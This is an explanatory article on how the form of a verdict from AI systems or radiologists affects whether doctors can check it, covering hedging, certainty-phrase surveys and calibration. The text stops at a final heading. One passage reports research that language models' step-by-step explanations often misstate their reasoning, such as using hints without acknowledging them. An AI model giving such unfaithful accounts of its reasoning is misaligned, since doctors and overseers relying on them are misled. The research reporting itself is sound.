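# How the Form of an AI Verdict Affects Whether People Can Question It

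## What the form of a verdict is and what it takes to question one

AI systems read X-rays, check factual claims and assess applications for loans and public benefits. In many of these settings, the system supplies a conclusion and a doctor, editor or official decides what to do with it. A verdict here is a conclusion that an AI system or a human expert gives to a recipient, the person who remains responsible for the decision.

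The form of a verdict is everything about it except its content: the certainty attached to it, the reasons that come with it, the number of options, the timing, the channel, and whether the recipient can reply. Software that searches chest X-rays for abnormalities typically marks the suspicious area and adds a confidence score, according to *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (2023). A chatbot may produce a page of argument about the same X-ray. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, dictates a report. Any of these verdicts can be wrong, and the recipient is often the last person with a chance to catch the error.

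### One finding in six forms

Suppose a family doctor sends a 61-year-old woman with a cough for a chest X-ray. The film shows a nodule, a round spot 14 millimetres across, in the upper part of the right lung. Most nodules are harmless (an old infection can leave one, called a granuloma), but some are cancer. An AI system analyses the film and classifies this one as probably cancer. The patient, the film and the wordings below are invented.

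| Form | What the doctor receives |
|---|---|
| Bare label | Malignant nodule, right upper lobe. |
| Percentage | Nodule, right upper lobe. Probability of malignancy: 70%. |
| Hedged phrase | Nodular opacity, right upper lobe. Malignancy cannot be excluded. Clinical correlation recommended. |
| Differential diagnosis | 1. Lung cancer. 2. Granuloma. 3. Hamartoma (a benign growth). 4. Pneumonia with a round outline. |
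| Step-by-step explanation | The nodule has an irregular edge. It contains no visible calcium; old granulomas often do. It is absent from the film of two years ago. The patient smokes. A new, irregular, uncalcified nodule in a smoker is most likely cancer. |
| Stated doubt with an invitation to discuss | Probably cancer, about 70%. A rib crosses the lower edge of the nodule, so the film does not show whether that edge is smooth. A CT scan would. Please reply if the patient has had a recent chest infection or has older films elsewhere. |

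Given only the label, the doctor can look at the film and form an opinion from scratch. A doctor who lacks the skill to do that can only accept or disregard the label.

A percentage gives the doctor nothing about this particular nodule to look up or dispute, but it does help the doctor decide how much to investigate, since 70% justifies a biopsy sooner than 5% would. People can also check the system over time by collecting a few hundred verdicts marked 70% and counting how many of the nodules turned out to be cancer. Researchers call the match between stated certainty and actual frequency calibration. The doctor has to know what the number measures, though. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024) describes lung-nodule software that showed a probability beside an icon for high, medium or low confidence. "High confidence" that a nodule was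 malignant appeared with a probability of 0.38, so most nodules with that icon were benign. "Low confidence" that a nodule was benign appeared with 0.94, so a doctor who looked only at the icons would have trusted the wrong verdicts.

The hedged phrase gives the doctor the least information. A plain X-ray can rule out cancer in very few nodules, so the phrase would be true almost regardless of what the X-ray showed.

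A differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain a finding, shows the doctor the alternatives. The doctor may know something that isn't on the film, such as that the patient had tuberculosis as a child, which favours a granuloma, or has a fever this week, which favours pneumonia. The list in the table gives no reasons for its order. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared a fuller version, five conditions with a short justification for each, with a bare diagnosis and a step-by-step explanation. The form changed how often radiologists reached the right diagnosis.

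A doctor can disagree with the step-by-step explanation at five points, counting the final inference. One of these, whether the patient smokes, can be checked without any skill in reading X-rays. The statement of doubt is shorter, and from it the doctor learns which part of the verdict is weakest, the edge under the rib, and what would change the conclusion. Unlike the other forms, it needs a person or system that can receive the doctor's reply and revise the verdict.

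### What checking requires

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only so far as it helps the recipient verify the answer. In its clearest example, an AI system says that a maze has a path to the exit, and a person who wants to check that has to solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can check the answer by following the line. This can confirm the answer but can't refute it, because a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that no other path reaches the exit.

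The X-ray is a harder case than the maze. Suppose the doctor remembers that the patient gave up smoking decades ago. One step of the explanation is then wrong, but the nodule may still be cancer, which Fok and Weld call "right for the wrong reason". Or every step may be correct and the nodule still be a granuloma, which makes the explanation "plausible but wrong". From the psychology of groups, they take four conditions under which one person can demonstrate a correct answer to others: the group shares a language or a system of rules; it has enough information to settle the question; those who could not find the answer know enough to recognise it; and the person who has the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The form of a verdict cannot supply missing information, which for many nodules comes only from a biopsy or a later scan. It can put the argument into terms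 a non-specialist can judge and leave room for the answer to be demonstrated.

Non-specialists can also contribute information of their own. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, gives two reasons why doctors disagree with a radiologist: they judge that the patient needs a different action, or further clinical information has come to light. For a family doctor, new information is the stronger ground for disagreeing. If the verdict is given in a form that shows the facts behind it, the doctor can compare the new information with those facts.

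Step-by-step explanations have a further weakness when a language model writes them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that the steps often differ from the computation that produced the answer. In one test, researchers slipped the answer into the question as a hint. Models usually adopted it, but two models from early 2025 acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models name the clinical concepts behind their answers to medical exam questions, then deleted those concepts from each question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. This test probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because when two findings each suffice for a diagnosis, deleting either one changes nothing. Still, their advice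 to treat such explanations as hypotheses about the model's reasoning is sound.

Fok and Weld hold that for a single decision, whether a stated reason actually produced the answer matters less than it seems, since the reason can help the recipient verify the answer either way. They are right that the doctor can check the smoking history whatever the software computed, but the doctor cannot assume that the smoking history affected the verdict, or that correcting it would change the system's conclusion.

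### Hedging and stated uncertainty

A hedged phrase and a clear statement of doubt can express the same amount of uncertainty, but radiologists insist on the difference between them. McCoubrie adopts a definition of hedging as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". One way to tell the two apart is to ask what could show the wording to be mistaken. Nothing the doctor finds later will contradict a hedge such as "cannot be excluded". A clear statement of doubt can turn out to be wrong, for example if a CT scan shows that the edge under the rib was never in question, or if a run of verdicts given at 70% is right only half the time.

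*Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (2024) lists several reasons radiologists hedge: real diagnostic difficulty, fear of legal trouble, and a wish to soften bad news or leave room for reinterpretation as a condition develops. McCoubrie cites evidence that hedging does not protect a radiologist from liability. Brady (2018) gives examples of hedging in *Radiology reporting*. "No fracture identified" can leave the reader wondering how carefully the radiologist looked. With "Clinical correlation recommended", the radiologist asks doctors to do what they would do anyway, which Brady compares to a doctor requesting a scan and telling the radiologist to examine the images carefully. Brady quotes the advice to "Get off the fence or explain why you are on it".

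McCoubrie describes four constructive ways for radiologists to express doubt. They can use a standard vocabulary in which each phrase has a fixed meaning, use a grading scale if one exists for the organ in question, or take the case to a meeting of the specialists involved. They can also explain the doubt in ordinary words in the report's conclusion, much as they would to a colleague, and invite the other doctor to discuss it. McCoubrie prefers this plain explanation because few radiologists use the standard vocabularies, the scales cover few conditions, and meetings have time for only a limited number of patients.

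Some wordings mean different things to different readers. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (2026) gives the example of a scan for blood clots in the lungs with the result "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level", and classes the last four words as a hedge. To a reader who knows the anatomy, they are a precise limit, meaning that the scan was good enough to rule out clots in the large arteries but that clots may remain in the smaller branches. A tired doctor in an emergency department may read "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" and stop there.

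### Two failures and why the agreement rate hides them

A recipient can go wrong by rubber-stamping verdicts or by ignoring them, that is, by following them or setting them aside regardless of whether they are right. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, calls these tendencies automation bias and algorithmic aversion. Other researchers use the terms overreliance and underreliance.

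Researchers measure either failure by counting how often the recipient's decision matches the verdict. Spitzer and colleagues call the share of matches adherence and the rest overriding, and they count adherence separately for right and wrong verdicts. An invented example shows why this separation is essential. An AI system gives verdicts on 100 cases and is right in 80, and three readers see all 100 verdicts. Overriding a right verdict always produces an error, but overriding a wrong one leads to the right answer half the time, because the reader may replace one mistake with another.

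| Reader | Follows right verdicts | Follows wrong verdicts | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% (76 of 80) | 90% (18 of 20) | 94% | 77% |
| B | 95% (76 of 80) | 30% (6 of 20) | 82% | 83% |
| C | 50% (40 of 80) | 50% (10 of 20) | 50% | 45% |

Reader A is close to rubber-stamping. A overrides two wrong verdicts, gets one of those cases right, and finishes with 77 correct answers. The AI system alone would have had 80, so three fewer patients got a correct diagnosis because of A's review. B overrides 14 wrong verdicts and gets seven of those cases right, but also changes four correct verdicts to wrong answers. B still finishes with more correct answers than the AI system alone. C does no better than chance at choosing which verdicts to override.

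A manager who saw only the agreement column would probably rank A first. The arithmetic explains why that column misleads. Let *a* be the share of verdicts that are right, *r* and *w* the adherence to right and wrong verdicts, and *q* the chance that overriding a wrong verdict leads to the right answer. Then:

agreement = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

final accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*) × *q*

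Following more wrong verdicts raises agreement and lowers accuracy. Two readers can have the same agreement rate and very different results. A reader D who followed 80% of the right verdicts and 90% of the wrong ones would agree with the AI system in 82 cases, as B does, but would be right in only 65. A useful form widens the gap between *r* and *w*.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, makes the same criticism of agreement rates, which eight of the experiments reported. It extends the criticism to switch rates, the share of cases in which people change their minds after seeing the verdict, because a switch may go from right to wrong as easily as from wrong to right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that a person who agrees with the AI system may have reached the same conclusion independently.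 For that reason, most of the experiments in the review had participants record an opinion first, then see the verdict and decide again.

Following one wrong verdict proves little about the reader. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to defer to the system, even in the rare case when it is wrong. Rubber-stamping is a pattern over many cases, and nobody can measure it without being able to establish afterwards which verdicts were right.

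### The radiologist as a comparison

Radiologists gave verdicts to other doctors long before AI systems did. Brady cites a letter from May 1896 in which William J. Morton of New York described an abdominal X-ray to a colleague, in much the same form as today's prose reports. The modern report resembles an AI verdict. It is a specialist's opinion, often based on incomplete information, and Brady thinks many reports are best regarded as "an invitation to a conversation". It goes to the referrer, the doctor who ordered the scan, who is usually less skilled at reading scans and remains responsible for treating the patient. In most cases the written report is the only contact between the radiologist and the referrer.

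Referrers rely heavily on that text. *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,253 French doctors in 2023 and 2024. About 17% read only the conclusion, and 56% copied it word for word into the patient's record. These figures are self-reported and come from the 7% of invited doctors who responded, so the true figures may well be worse. Surgeons looked at the images themselves more often than other physicians did, and were also more likely to call when they disagreed with a preliminary report (32% against 17%). Doctors who can check the evidence seem more willing to dispute the verdict.

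The comparison also fails in other ways. A referrer often knows the radiologist. Brady recalls that before digital images, a doctor who wanted an urgent result had to walk to the radiology department, and the two learned each other's needs and quirks. In the French survey, senior doctors paid more attention to the radiologist's name than junior ones did. Doctors can also learn how an AI system tends to behave, until an update changes it. Off-site reporting has already made many radiologists strangers to their referrers, and Brady warns that such a referrer may miss what the radiologist meant by a particular choice of words. But the referrer can still telephone the radiologist and ask, which isn't possible with a mark and a score on a film.

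The people receiving the verdict also differ. Spitzer and colleagues tested radiologists, who can read the scan without help, whereas 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or other novices. A referrer falls somewhere between these groups, having limited skill in reading the image but knowing the patient well.

Liability also separates the two. A radiologist is legally liable for a wrong interpretation and, as McCoubrie notes, now has a legal duty to ensure that urgent reports arrive. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* (2025) finds little precedent for holding the companies behind language models liable for wrong medical advice, partly because many models add a disclaimer or suggest seeing a doctor. Responsibility stays with the person who receives the advice. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026) describes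 a doctor who suspects an abnormality on a scan but drops the suspicion after seeing that the AI system found none, and the patient is later harmed. The Japanese health ministry treats the AI system as a tool and the final diagnosis as the doctor's own.

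## What surveys show about how certainty phrases are understood

A radiologist who writes "suspicious for cancer" has a degree of certainty in mind, which the referring doctor has to infer from the words. If they interpret the phrase differently, they can disagree about a patient without either noticing. For more than twenty years, researchers have tried to measure such differences, mostly by giving doctors lists of phrases and asking what each one means.

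### Ranking phrases and choosing among them

Later researchers often cite *Is terminology used effectively to convey diagnostic certainty in radiology reports?* (2003), in which Khorasani and colleagues asked radiologists and referring doctors to rank common phrases by certainty. The two groups agreed poorly. The list had 15 phrases according to Lacson and colleagues (2018) in *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, but 12 according to Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues in *How certain are radiologists*. Radiologists agreed most on "diagnostic of" and "unlikely", which are near the ends of the scale, and less on "likely" and "consistent with".

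Part of the disagreement may arise because it is hard to put a dozen phrases in a consistent order. Lakhani and colleagues gave radiologists at a large teaching hospital an easier task, which was to place each of 26 phrases on a five-point scale from under 10% to over 90%. The 54 who replied were fairly consistent, and all of them gave "very unlikely" the lowest score. For most phrases the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary around the average, was between 0.4 and 0.7 points. "Not excluded", which is similar to the hedge in the invented nodule report, had the widest spread (0.74).

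*Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (Shinagare et al., 2019) reports a survey at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that asked radiologists which of 16 phrases they would use for each of six levels of certainty. Of the 239 radiologists, 142 answered.

| Level of certainty | Most popular phrase | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
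| 100% confident | consistent with | 45.1% |
| Very high likelihood | highly suggestive of | 46.5% |
| High likelihood | most likely | 31.0% |
| Intermediate likelihood | may represent | 50.7% |
| Low likelihood | unlikely | 47.2% |
| Very low likelihood | very unlikely | 40.1% |

Only "may represent" received a majority, and it was a narrow one. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.217, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

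That figure probably overstates the danger to readers. If one radiologist writes "most likely" and another writes "probably" for the same degree of certainty, alpha falls, but the difference doesn't mislead the referrer as long as everyone reads the two phrases alike. Readers can be misled when the same phrase is used for two levels of certainty. "Consistent with" is an obvious candidate. It was the favourite wording for complete certainty, yet in ordinary English a cough is consistent with lung cancer even though most people with a cough don't have it.

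Radiologists at one academic hospital rarely used well-understood certainty phrases. Lacson and colleagues searched the conclusions of 5,598 abdominal imaging reports produced there between July and September 2016 and found at least one of 16 certainty phrases in 2,071 reports (37%). Only 119 of those (6%) contained a phrase on whose meaning earlier research had found good agreement between radiologists and referrers: "diagnostic of", "represents" or "unlikely". The most common phrases were "likely" and "may represent". The share of reports with a well-understood phrase ranged from 0% to 14% among individual senior radiologists, and was no higher or lower when a trainee helped write the report.

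All three well-understood phrases express strong belief or strong doubt, so a radiologist who thinks a lesion has a 60% chance of being cancer can't honestly use any of them. It would therefore be unfair to blame the 6% on carelessness.

### Close averages and scattered individuals

Averages can hide how much individuals disagree about what a phrase means. Da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors at a cancer centre in São Paulo to score ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). The two groups' averages were close for many terms. "Suggestive", for example, averaged 7.80 among the radiologists and 7.59 among the referring doctors. But agreement between individuals was poor, with a kappa of 0.10 to 0.35 (kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement).

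| Term | Radiologists: average (range) | Referrers: average (range) | Standard deviation of the gap between one radiologist and one referrer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 9.21 (1–10) | 9.24 (6–10) | 1.7 |
| Suspicious | 8.20 (6–10) | 7.44 (5–9) | 1.4 |
| Suggestive | 7.80 (5–9) | 7.59 (5–10) | 1.5 |
| Probably | 7.75 (3–10) | 8.03 (6–9) | 1.3 |
| Possible | 6.93 (2–9) | 7.79 (5–9) | 1.8 |
| Nonspecific | 4.48 (1–10) | 4.59 (1–10) | 3.0 |

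Both results can be true. Suppose half the referrers score a term 5 and the other half 9, while every radiologist scores it 7. The two groups have the same average, even though no referrer agrees with any radiologist.

Each report has one writer and usually one main reader, so the patient is affected by how differently those two people understand a phrase. If radiologists' scores have standard deviation *s*₁ and referrers' scores have standard deviation *s*₂, the gap between a randomly chosen radiologist and a randomly chosen referrer has standard deviation √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two people will be more than two points apart on "suggestive" about 18% of the time. On "nonspecific", they will be that far apart about half the time, even though the averages differ by only 0.11. The real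 spread is probably a little narrower, because a few of the extreme answers look like mistakes. At least one radiologist gave "compatible" a 1, perhaps after reading the scale upside down.

The averages also match less well than da Silva and colleagues suggest. Among the four middle terms, the radiologists ranked "suspicious" highest, followed by "suggestive", "probably" and "possible". The referrers ranked "suspicious" lowest, after "probably", "possible" and "suggestive". The gaps on "suspicious" and "possible" are too large to be explained by chance (the published figures give *t* values of about 3.9 and 3.4). The doctors presumably scored the Portuguese words, so the exact order may not carry over to English. The disagreement over "suspicious" matters at a cancer centre because a referrer who underrates the word has no reason to telephone the radiologist.

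Some surveys are more reassuring. Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, asked 32 radiologists and 42 emergency physicians at one academic institution what probability each of 18 common phrases conveyed. The groups differed significantly on only one, "compatible with", which the radiologists read as stronger. But with samples this small, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference on another phrase, and it again compared groups rather than individuals.

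When radiologists and other doctors interpret the words differently, radiologists usually read them as stronger. Diagnostic Imaging's *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?* describes a survey about metastatic disease (cancer that has spread). Radiologists and primary care doctors broadly agreed on the significance of ten wordings, but radiologists assigned a higher likelihood to five of them, including "suspicious for" and "consistent with".

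A Stanford survey found the same tendency. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Communication emphasis churns lexicon polemics*, the radiologist A. J. Yun took the 11 most common modifiers from 250 chest X-ray reports and asked 20 radiologists and 20 internists to put a percentage on each. Some saw the words next to heart failure and others next to lung cancer. Respondents took the same words to mean a higher probability of heart failure than of cancer, which makes it harder to give each phrase one meaning. They may have been allowing for how common each disease is, or for radiologists' reluctance to miss a cancer.

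Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* that the rest of the sentence also affects how much certainty a phrase conveys, so "probably pneumonia" differs from "probably pneumonia given patient history". Because experts rate individual phrases inconsistently, the researchers used comparisons instead. They showed six doctors 50 random pairs of phrases, with five example sentences for each phrase, and asked which phrase in each pair conveyed more certainty. The doctors agreed well (kappa 0.72). A ranking of 42 phrases, based on thousands of similar comparisons by four language models, matched the doctors' choices in 78% of the pairs on average. But random pairs include many easy ones, and a referrer who knows that "likely" is stronger than "possible" still doesn't know whether "likely" means 60% or 90%.

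### How patients read the same words

Patients increasingly read their own radiology reports. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis asked 138 outpatients and 133 radiologists how likely cancer was under ten wordings, on a scale from 1 (0–25%) to 5 (100%). The 115 patients and 59 radiologists who answered differed significantly on eight of the ten, according to Ridley (2016) in *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear*.

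Both groups gave their lowest scores to "metastatic disease cannot be excluded", though the patients took it somewhat more seriously than the radiologists did. The phrase literally commits the radiologist to almost nothing, but readers seem to take it as a sign that the radiologist doubts the diagnosis. If a radiologist uses it only to avoid commitment, readers will be more reassured than the radiologist intended.

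Patients gave similar scores to some phrases that radiologists scored very differently. The 95% confidence intervals for patients' scores were 2.4 to 2.9 for "consistent with" and 2.4 to 2.8 for "may represent". For radiologists, they were 3.9 to 4.2 for "consistent with" and 2.3 to 2.6 for "may represent". A radiologist can therefore write "consistent with" to mean that cancer is very likely, while the patient thinks it is about as likely as not.

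The patients made the opposite error with "probably metastatic disease". Their median score was 5, so at least half of them took "probably" to mean 100%. They read the phrase as more certain than "diagnostic for metastatic disease", which radiologists rated at or near certainty.

### What readers infer from silence

Readers also draw conclusions from what a report leaves out. The best-known opinion surveys about radiology reports are COVER, for clinicians, and ROVER, for radiologists. In *The radiology report as seen by radiologists and referring clinicians*, Bosmans, Weyler and colleagues (2011) invited 3,884 clinicians and 292 radiologists to agree or disagree with 46 statements, and analysed 873 completed forms. Most clinicians were satisfied with the reports they received, and a large majority agreed that the radiologist is the best person to interpret the images.

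Mehta, Assimacopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, ran surveys of the same design in South Dakota. Of 103 clinicians, 63% agreed that if a report doesn't mention an organ, the radiologist hasn't looked at it closely. Three of the seven radiologists who answered also agreed, but seven is too few for a useful comparison. The split among the clinicians matters more, because most read the omission as a gap in the examination, while many of the others presumably took it to mean that nothing was wrong.

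The same doubt affects findings that support a diagnosis. If a radiologist reports "congestive heart failure" without mentioning an enlarged heart, the heart may have been normal in size, or the radiologist may have thought the enlargement too obvious to mention. Rabaey and colleagues call this implicit uncertainty. It limits what a referrer can dispute, because nobody can check a reason the radiologist left out.

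In Mehta and colleagues' survey of South Dakota clinicians, 86% agreed that reports are easy to understand, and 73% disagreed that the radiologist's phrasing is to blame when a reader fails to understand one. This is consistent with the surveys of phrases, because a referrer who takes "suspicious" to mean 50% when the radiologist meant 75% doesn't notice the misunderstanding and so doesn't ask about it.

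Radiologists and clinicians also disagree about how much a report should contain. In a Swiss survey reported in *Decoding collaboration obstacles* (Gunzer, Brandi and colleagues, 2026), 21 neuroradiologists and 59 clinicians (neurologists, neurosurgeons and ear, nose and throat specialists) chose among four versions of a stroke report. The clinicians' favourite highlighted the facts that matter most in a stroke, such as bleeding and measurements of blood flow. It was the choice of 46% of clinicians and 10% of neuroradiologists. Among neuroradiologists, 48% preferred a short summary in bullet points, compared with 8% of clinicians.

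The clinicians' preference makes sense for people who intend to check a report, because they can compare the decisive measurements it names with the scan. Some 63% said they always look at the images themselves. When they disagreed with a report or were sure it had missed something, 34% always contacted the person responsible and another 27% did so regularly.

### Fixed vocabularies and the objections to them

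One remedy is to fix the meaning of each phrase in advance. Panicek and Hricak (2016), in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a list that they developed in 2009 at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. It has five levels:

| Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | More than 90% |
| Suspicious for, or probable | About 75% |
| Possible | About 50% |
| Less likely | About 25% |
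| Unlikely | Less than 10% |

The hospital includes the list in every report, so neither the referrer nor the patient has to guess what the phrases mean. When a radiologist writes "probable" under this system, later diagnoses can also show that claim to be wrong.

Without a printed list, even specialists in the subject sort the words differently. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, a study from Karachi, classed "may represent" as intermediate certainty and "may be" as low. A team in Bangkok counted "likely" and "suggestive of" as positive diagnoses but "probable" as undecided.

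Referrers like the idea of a fixed vocabulary more than radiologists do. In São Paulo, da Silva and colleagues found that 86% of referrers and 68% of radiologists thought it a great idea. Of the radiologists, 28% weren't fully convinced and would use it only when they thought it plausible, and 4% thought it would hinder their work or add nothing. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, switching to a fixed vocabulary took five years and required some cultural adaptation, but most people eventually approved of it.

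Radiologists' main worry is that standard forms leave too little room for judgment. Gunzer and colleagues accept that set formats can be a disadvantage in complicated cases, such as follow-up scans after tumour treatment, and note that radiologists may see templates as extra work. A Bangkok study, *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence. It compared the conclusions of 983 CT reports with two schemes that assign a level of certainty by rule, based on the width of the appendix and three signs of inflammation. The radiologists had left 15.5% of cases undecided. Under the schemes, 46.1% were "possible" or "probable" with a 6 mm cutoff, and 27.9% with a 7 mm cutoff.

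This is a good argument against rules that replace the radiologist's judgment. It is weaker against a vocabulary like the one in New York, which fixes only the wording and lets radiologists decide how sure they are. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues also give a reason to fix the wording. Two radiologists reread the 152 undecided reports without looking at the scans and judged that 33 were meant as negative. The conclusion of one was "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded." A surgeon reading that report might not have guessed that the radiologist considered the appendix normal.

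Some recipients don't want uncertainty expressed as a number. For *Physician Perspectives on Diagnostic Uncertainty in Radiographic Imaging Reports for Pulmonary Embolism* (2025), Westafer, Walsh and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency physicians and 17 hospital physicians in the United States about scans that leave it unclear whether a patient has a blood clot in the lungs. Many liked the idea of standard wording, but most resisted putting a figure on the uncertainty, and many feared that a figure would leave them without a clear course of action. Their concern is reasonable, because "40%" is of little use to a doctor who doesn't know at what probability to treat. Vague wording doesn't solve that problem either. Most of these doctors had no organised approach to uncertain reports, and they often started anti-clotting drugs and left further tests to someone else.

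Training can change how radiologists write, at least for a while. The Karachi researchers counted certainty phrases in 40 reports before teaching and in 50 reports after each of two sessions. The number per report fell from about two to about one, and phrases of intermediate certainty fell from 52 in the first sample to 28 in the last. The samples were small and covered different patients. Because the researchers counted only words, we can't tell whether the radiologists became more accurate or just learned to sound surer.

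### From the meaning of a phrase to a decision

Most of these surveys took place at a single institution, and the respondents were volunteers. In the South Dakota survey, only 12% of the clinicians replied. A larger problem is that respondents usually judged phrases from a list, without reference to a patient. A referrer reading a real report knows the patient's history and perhaps the radiologist's habits. That knowledge could help the referrer correct a misreading, or it could lead them to read an ambiguous phrase as confirming what they already expected.

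Surveys of meaning also don't record what anyone did next, though one study comes closer to recording decisions. In a study of how radiologists, referrers and patients perceive the wording of incidental findings, Rosenkrantz (2017) put the likelihood of follow-up imaging at 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and at 2% after "benign cyst". Whether the extra imaging leads to better care depends on how many of those cysts were tumours.

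Even when people agree on what a phrase means, it may not be well calibrated. A radiologist and a referring doctor may both take "probable" to mean 75% when only 40% of the "probable" cancers turn out to be cancer. Someone has to compare the reports with the patients' final diagnoses to discover the error.

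## What medical records show about whether the words are accurate

Most reports express likelihood in phrases rather than percentages, so a researcher has to decide what probability each phrase stands for before comparing the reports with final diagnoses.

### Measuring calibration when the verdict is a phrase

As a made-up example, suppose readers take "likely" to mean an 80% chance and "possible" to mean a 40% chance. A radiologist reads 200 chest X-rays and calls pneumonia either "likely" or "possible" on each, and later tests show which patients had it.

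| Phrase | Read as | X-rays | Pneumonia confirmed | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 points |
| Possible | 40% | 150 | 75 | 50% | 10 points |

This radiologist was overconfident with "likely" and underconfident with "possible". The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by how often the radiologist used each phrase:

(50 ÷ 200) × 0.20 + (150 ÷ 200) × 0.10 = 0.125

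More generally, let *S* be the stated probability, and let *Y* be 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Then:

expected calibration error = E[ | E[*Y* | *S*] − *S* | ]

The inner term, E[*Y* | *S*], is how often the finding was present in cases with stated probability *S*. The outer E averages over all cases. The absolute value keeps opposite errors from cancelling. Over all 200 X-rays, the average stated probability was 50% and pneumonia was present in 52.5%, so comparing only those two figures would not have revealed either error.

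A small sample can make a radiologist look overconfident by chance. If 30 of 50 cases are confirmed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, which excludes 80%. If six of ten are confirmed, the interval runs from about 30% to 90%, which is too wide to show that the radiologist is overconfident.

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, object to giving each phrase a single number, because people don't use phrases that precisely. In the Boston survey of 142 radiologists, 17.6% chose "possibly" for a likelihood of 10–25%, and nearly as many (16.9%) chose it for 25–75%. Wang and colleagues therefore represent each phrase by a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, with the same average and spread as the survey answers.

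"Maybe", for example, could be represented by Beta(2,2), a symmetrical curve centred on 50%. Its height at probability *x* is 6*x*(1 − *x*). About 30% of its area lies between 40% and 60%, about 25% in each of the neighbouring bands (20–40% and 60–80%), and about 10% at each end. A phrase such as "exactly equal probability" would have a much narrower curve, also centred on 50%.

To calculate the calibration error, Wang and colleagues divide the probability scale into 100 bands and split each report across them according to its phrase's curve. With only five bands, a "maybe" report would count as 0.30 of a report in the middle band and 0.10 in the lowest. Within each band, they compare the stated probability with the weighted share of reports in which the finding was present. The error is the average gap across the bands.

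### Chest X-rays checked against CT scans

Wang and colleagues applied this method to reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Among about 70,000 patients who had chest imaging between January and September 2023, they found 2,662 pairs of X-ray and CT reports from scans taken within 12 hours of each other. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report as the truth, because CT shows the chest in much more detail.

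The radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". They were generally underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. One radiologist often wrote "may", while another often wrote "likely". Two radiologists whose errors followed similar curves had different total errors.

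These errors could affect treatment. The MIT News article *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* gives the example of a doctor who orders a CT scan after reading "possible pneumonia" but starts antibiotics immediately after reading "likely pneumonia".

Wang and colleagues note that underconfidence at the low end and overconfidence at the high end match older research on how people perceive probabilities. But some of this pattern may come from the method. If a radiologist writes "maybe" on every report and half the patients have the disease, the method spreads these reports across the probability bands, and the observed frequency is 50% in every band. That looks like underconfidence in the 20% band and overconfidence in the 80% band. When "maybe" is modeled as Beta(2,2), the calibration error is 0.19, even though a reader who took "maybe" to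 mean 50% would have been right.

Mistakes in the CT labels would produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to extract each condition and its certainty phrase from the reports. The model was 97% accurate on X-ray reports and 91% on CT reports when they checked it against about 150 reports they had labelled by hand. If the model reversed one CT label in ten, a finding that was really there 95% of the time when the radiologist called it "present" would seem to be there only 86% of the time, and the radiologist would seem overconfident. A finding that was really there 2% of the time would seem to be there almost 12% of the time.

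The choice of patients also affects the results. Few people have a CT scan within hours of an X-ray unless a doctor is still worried, so when a CT scan follows an X-ray report that says "absent", the X-ray is more likely than usual to have missed something. The method less easily explains the difference between diseases, because spreading a phrase's weight around its average leaves the average unchanged. But CT also shows small areas of collapsed lung (atelectasis) that no radiologist could see on an X-ray, which would make radiologists look underconfident about atelectasis in particular. The study is therefore better evidence of differences between radiologists who see similar patients than of the size of anyone's errors.

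### Advice on which phrases to swap

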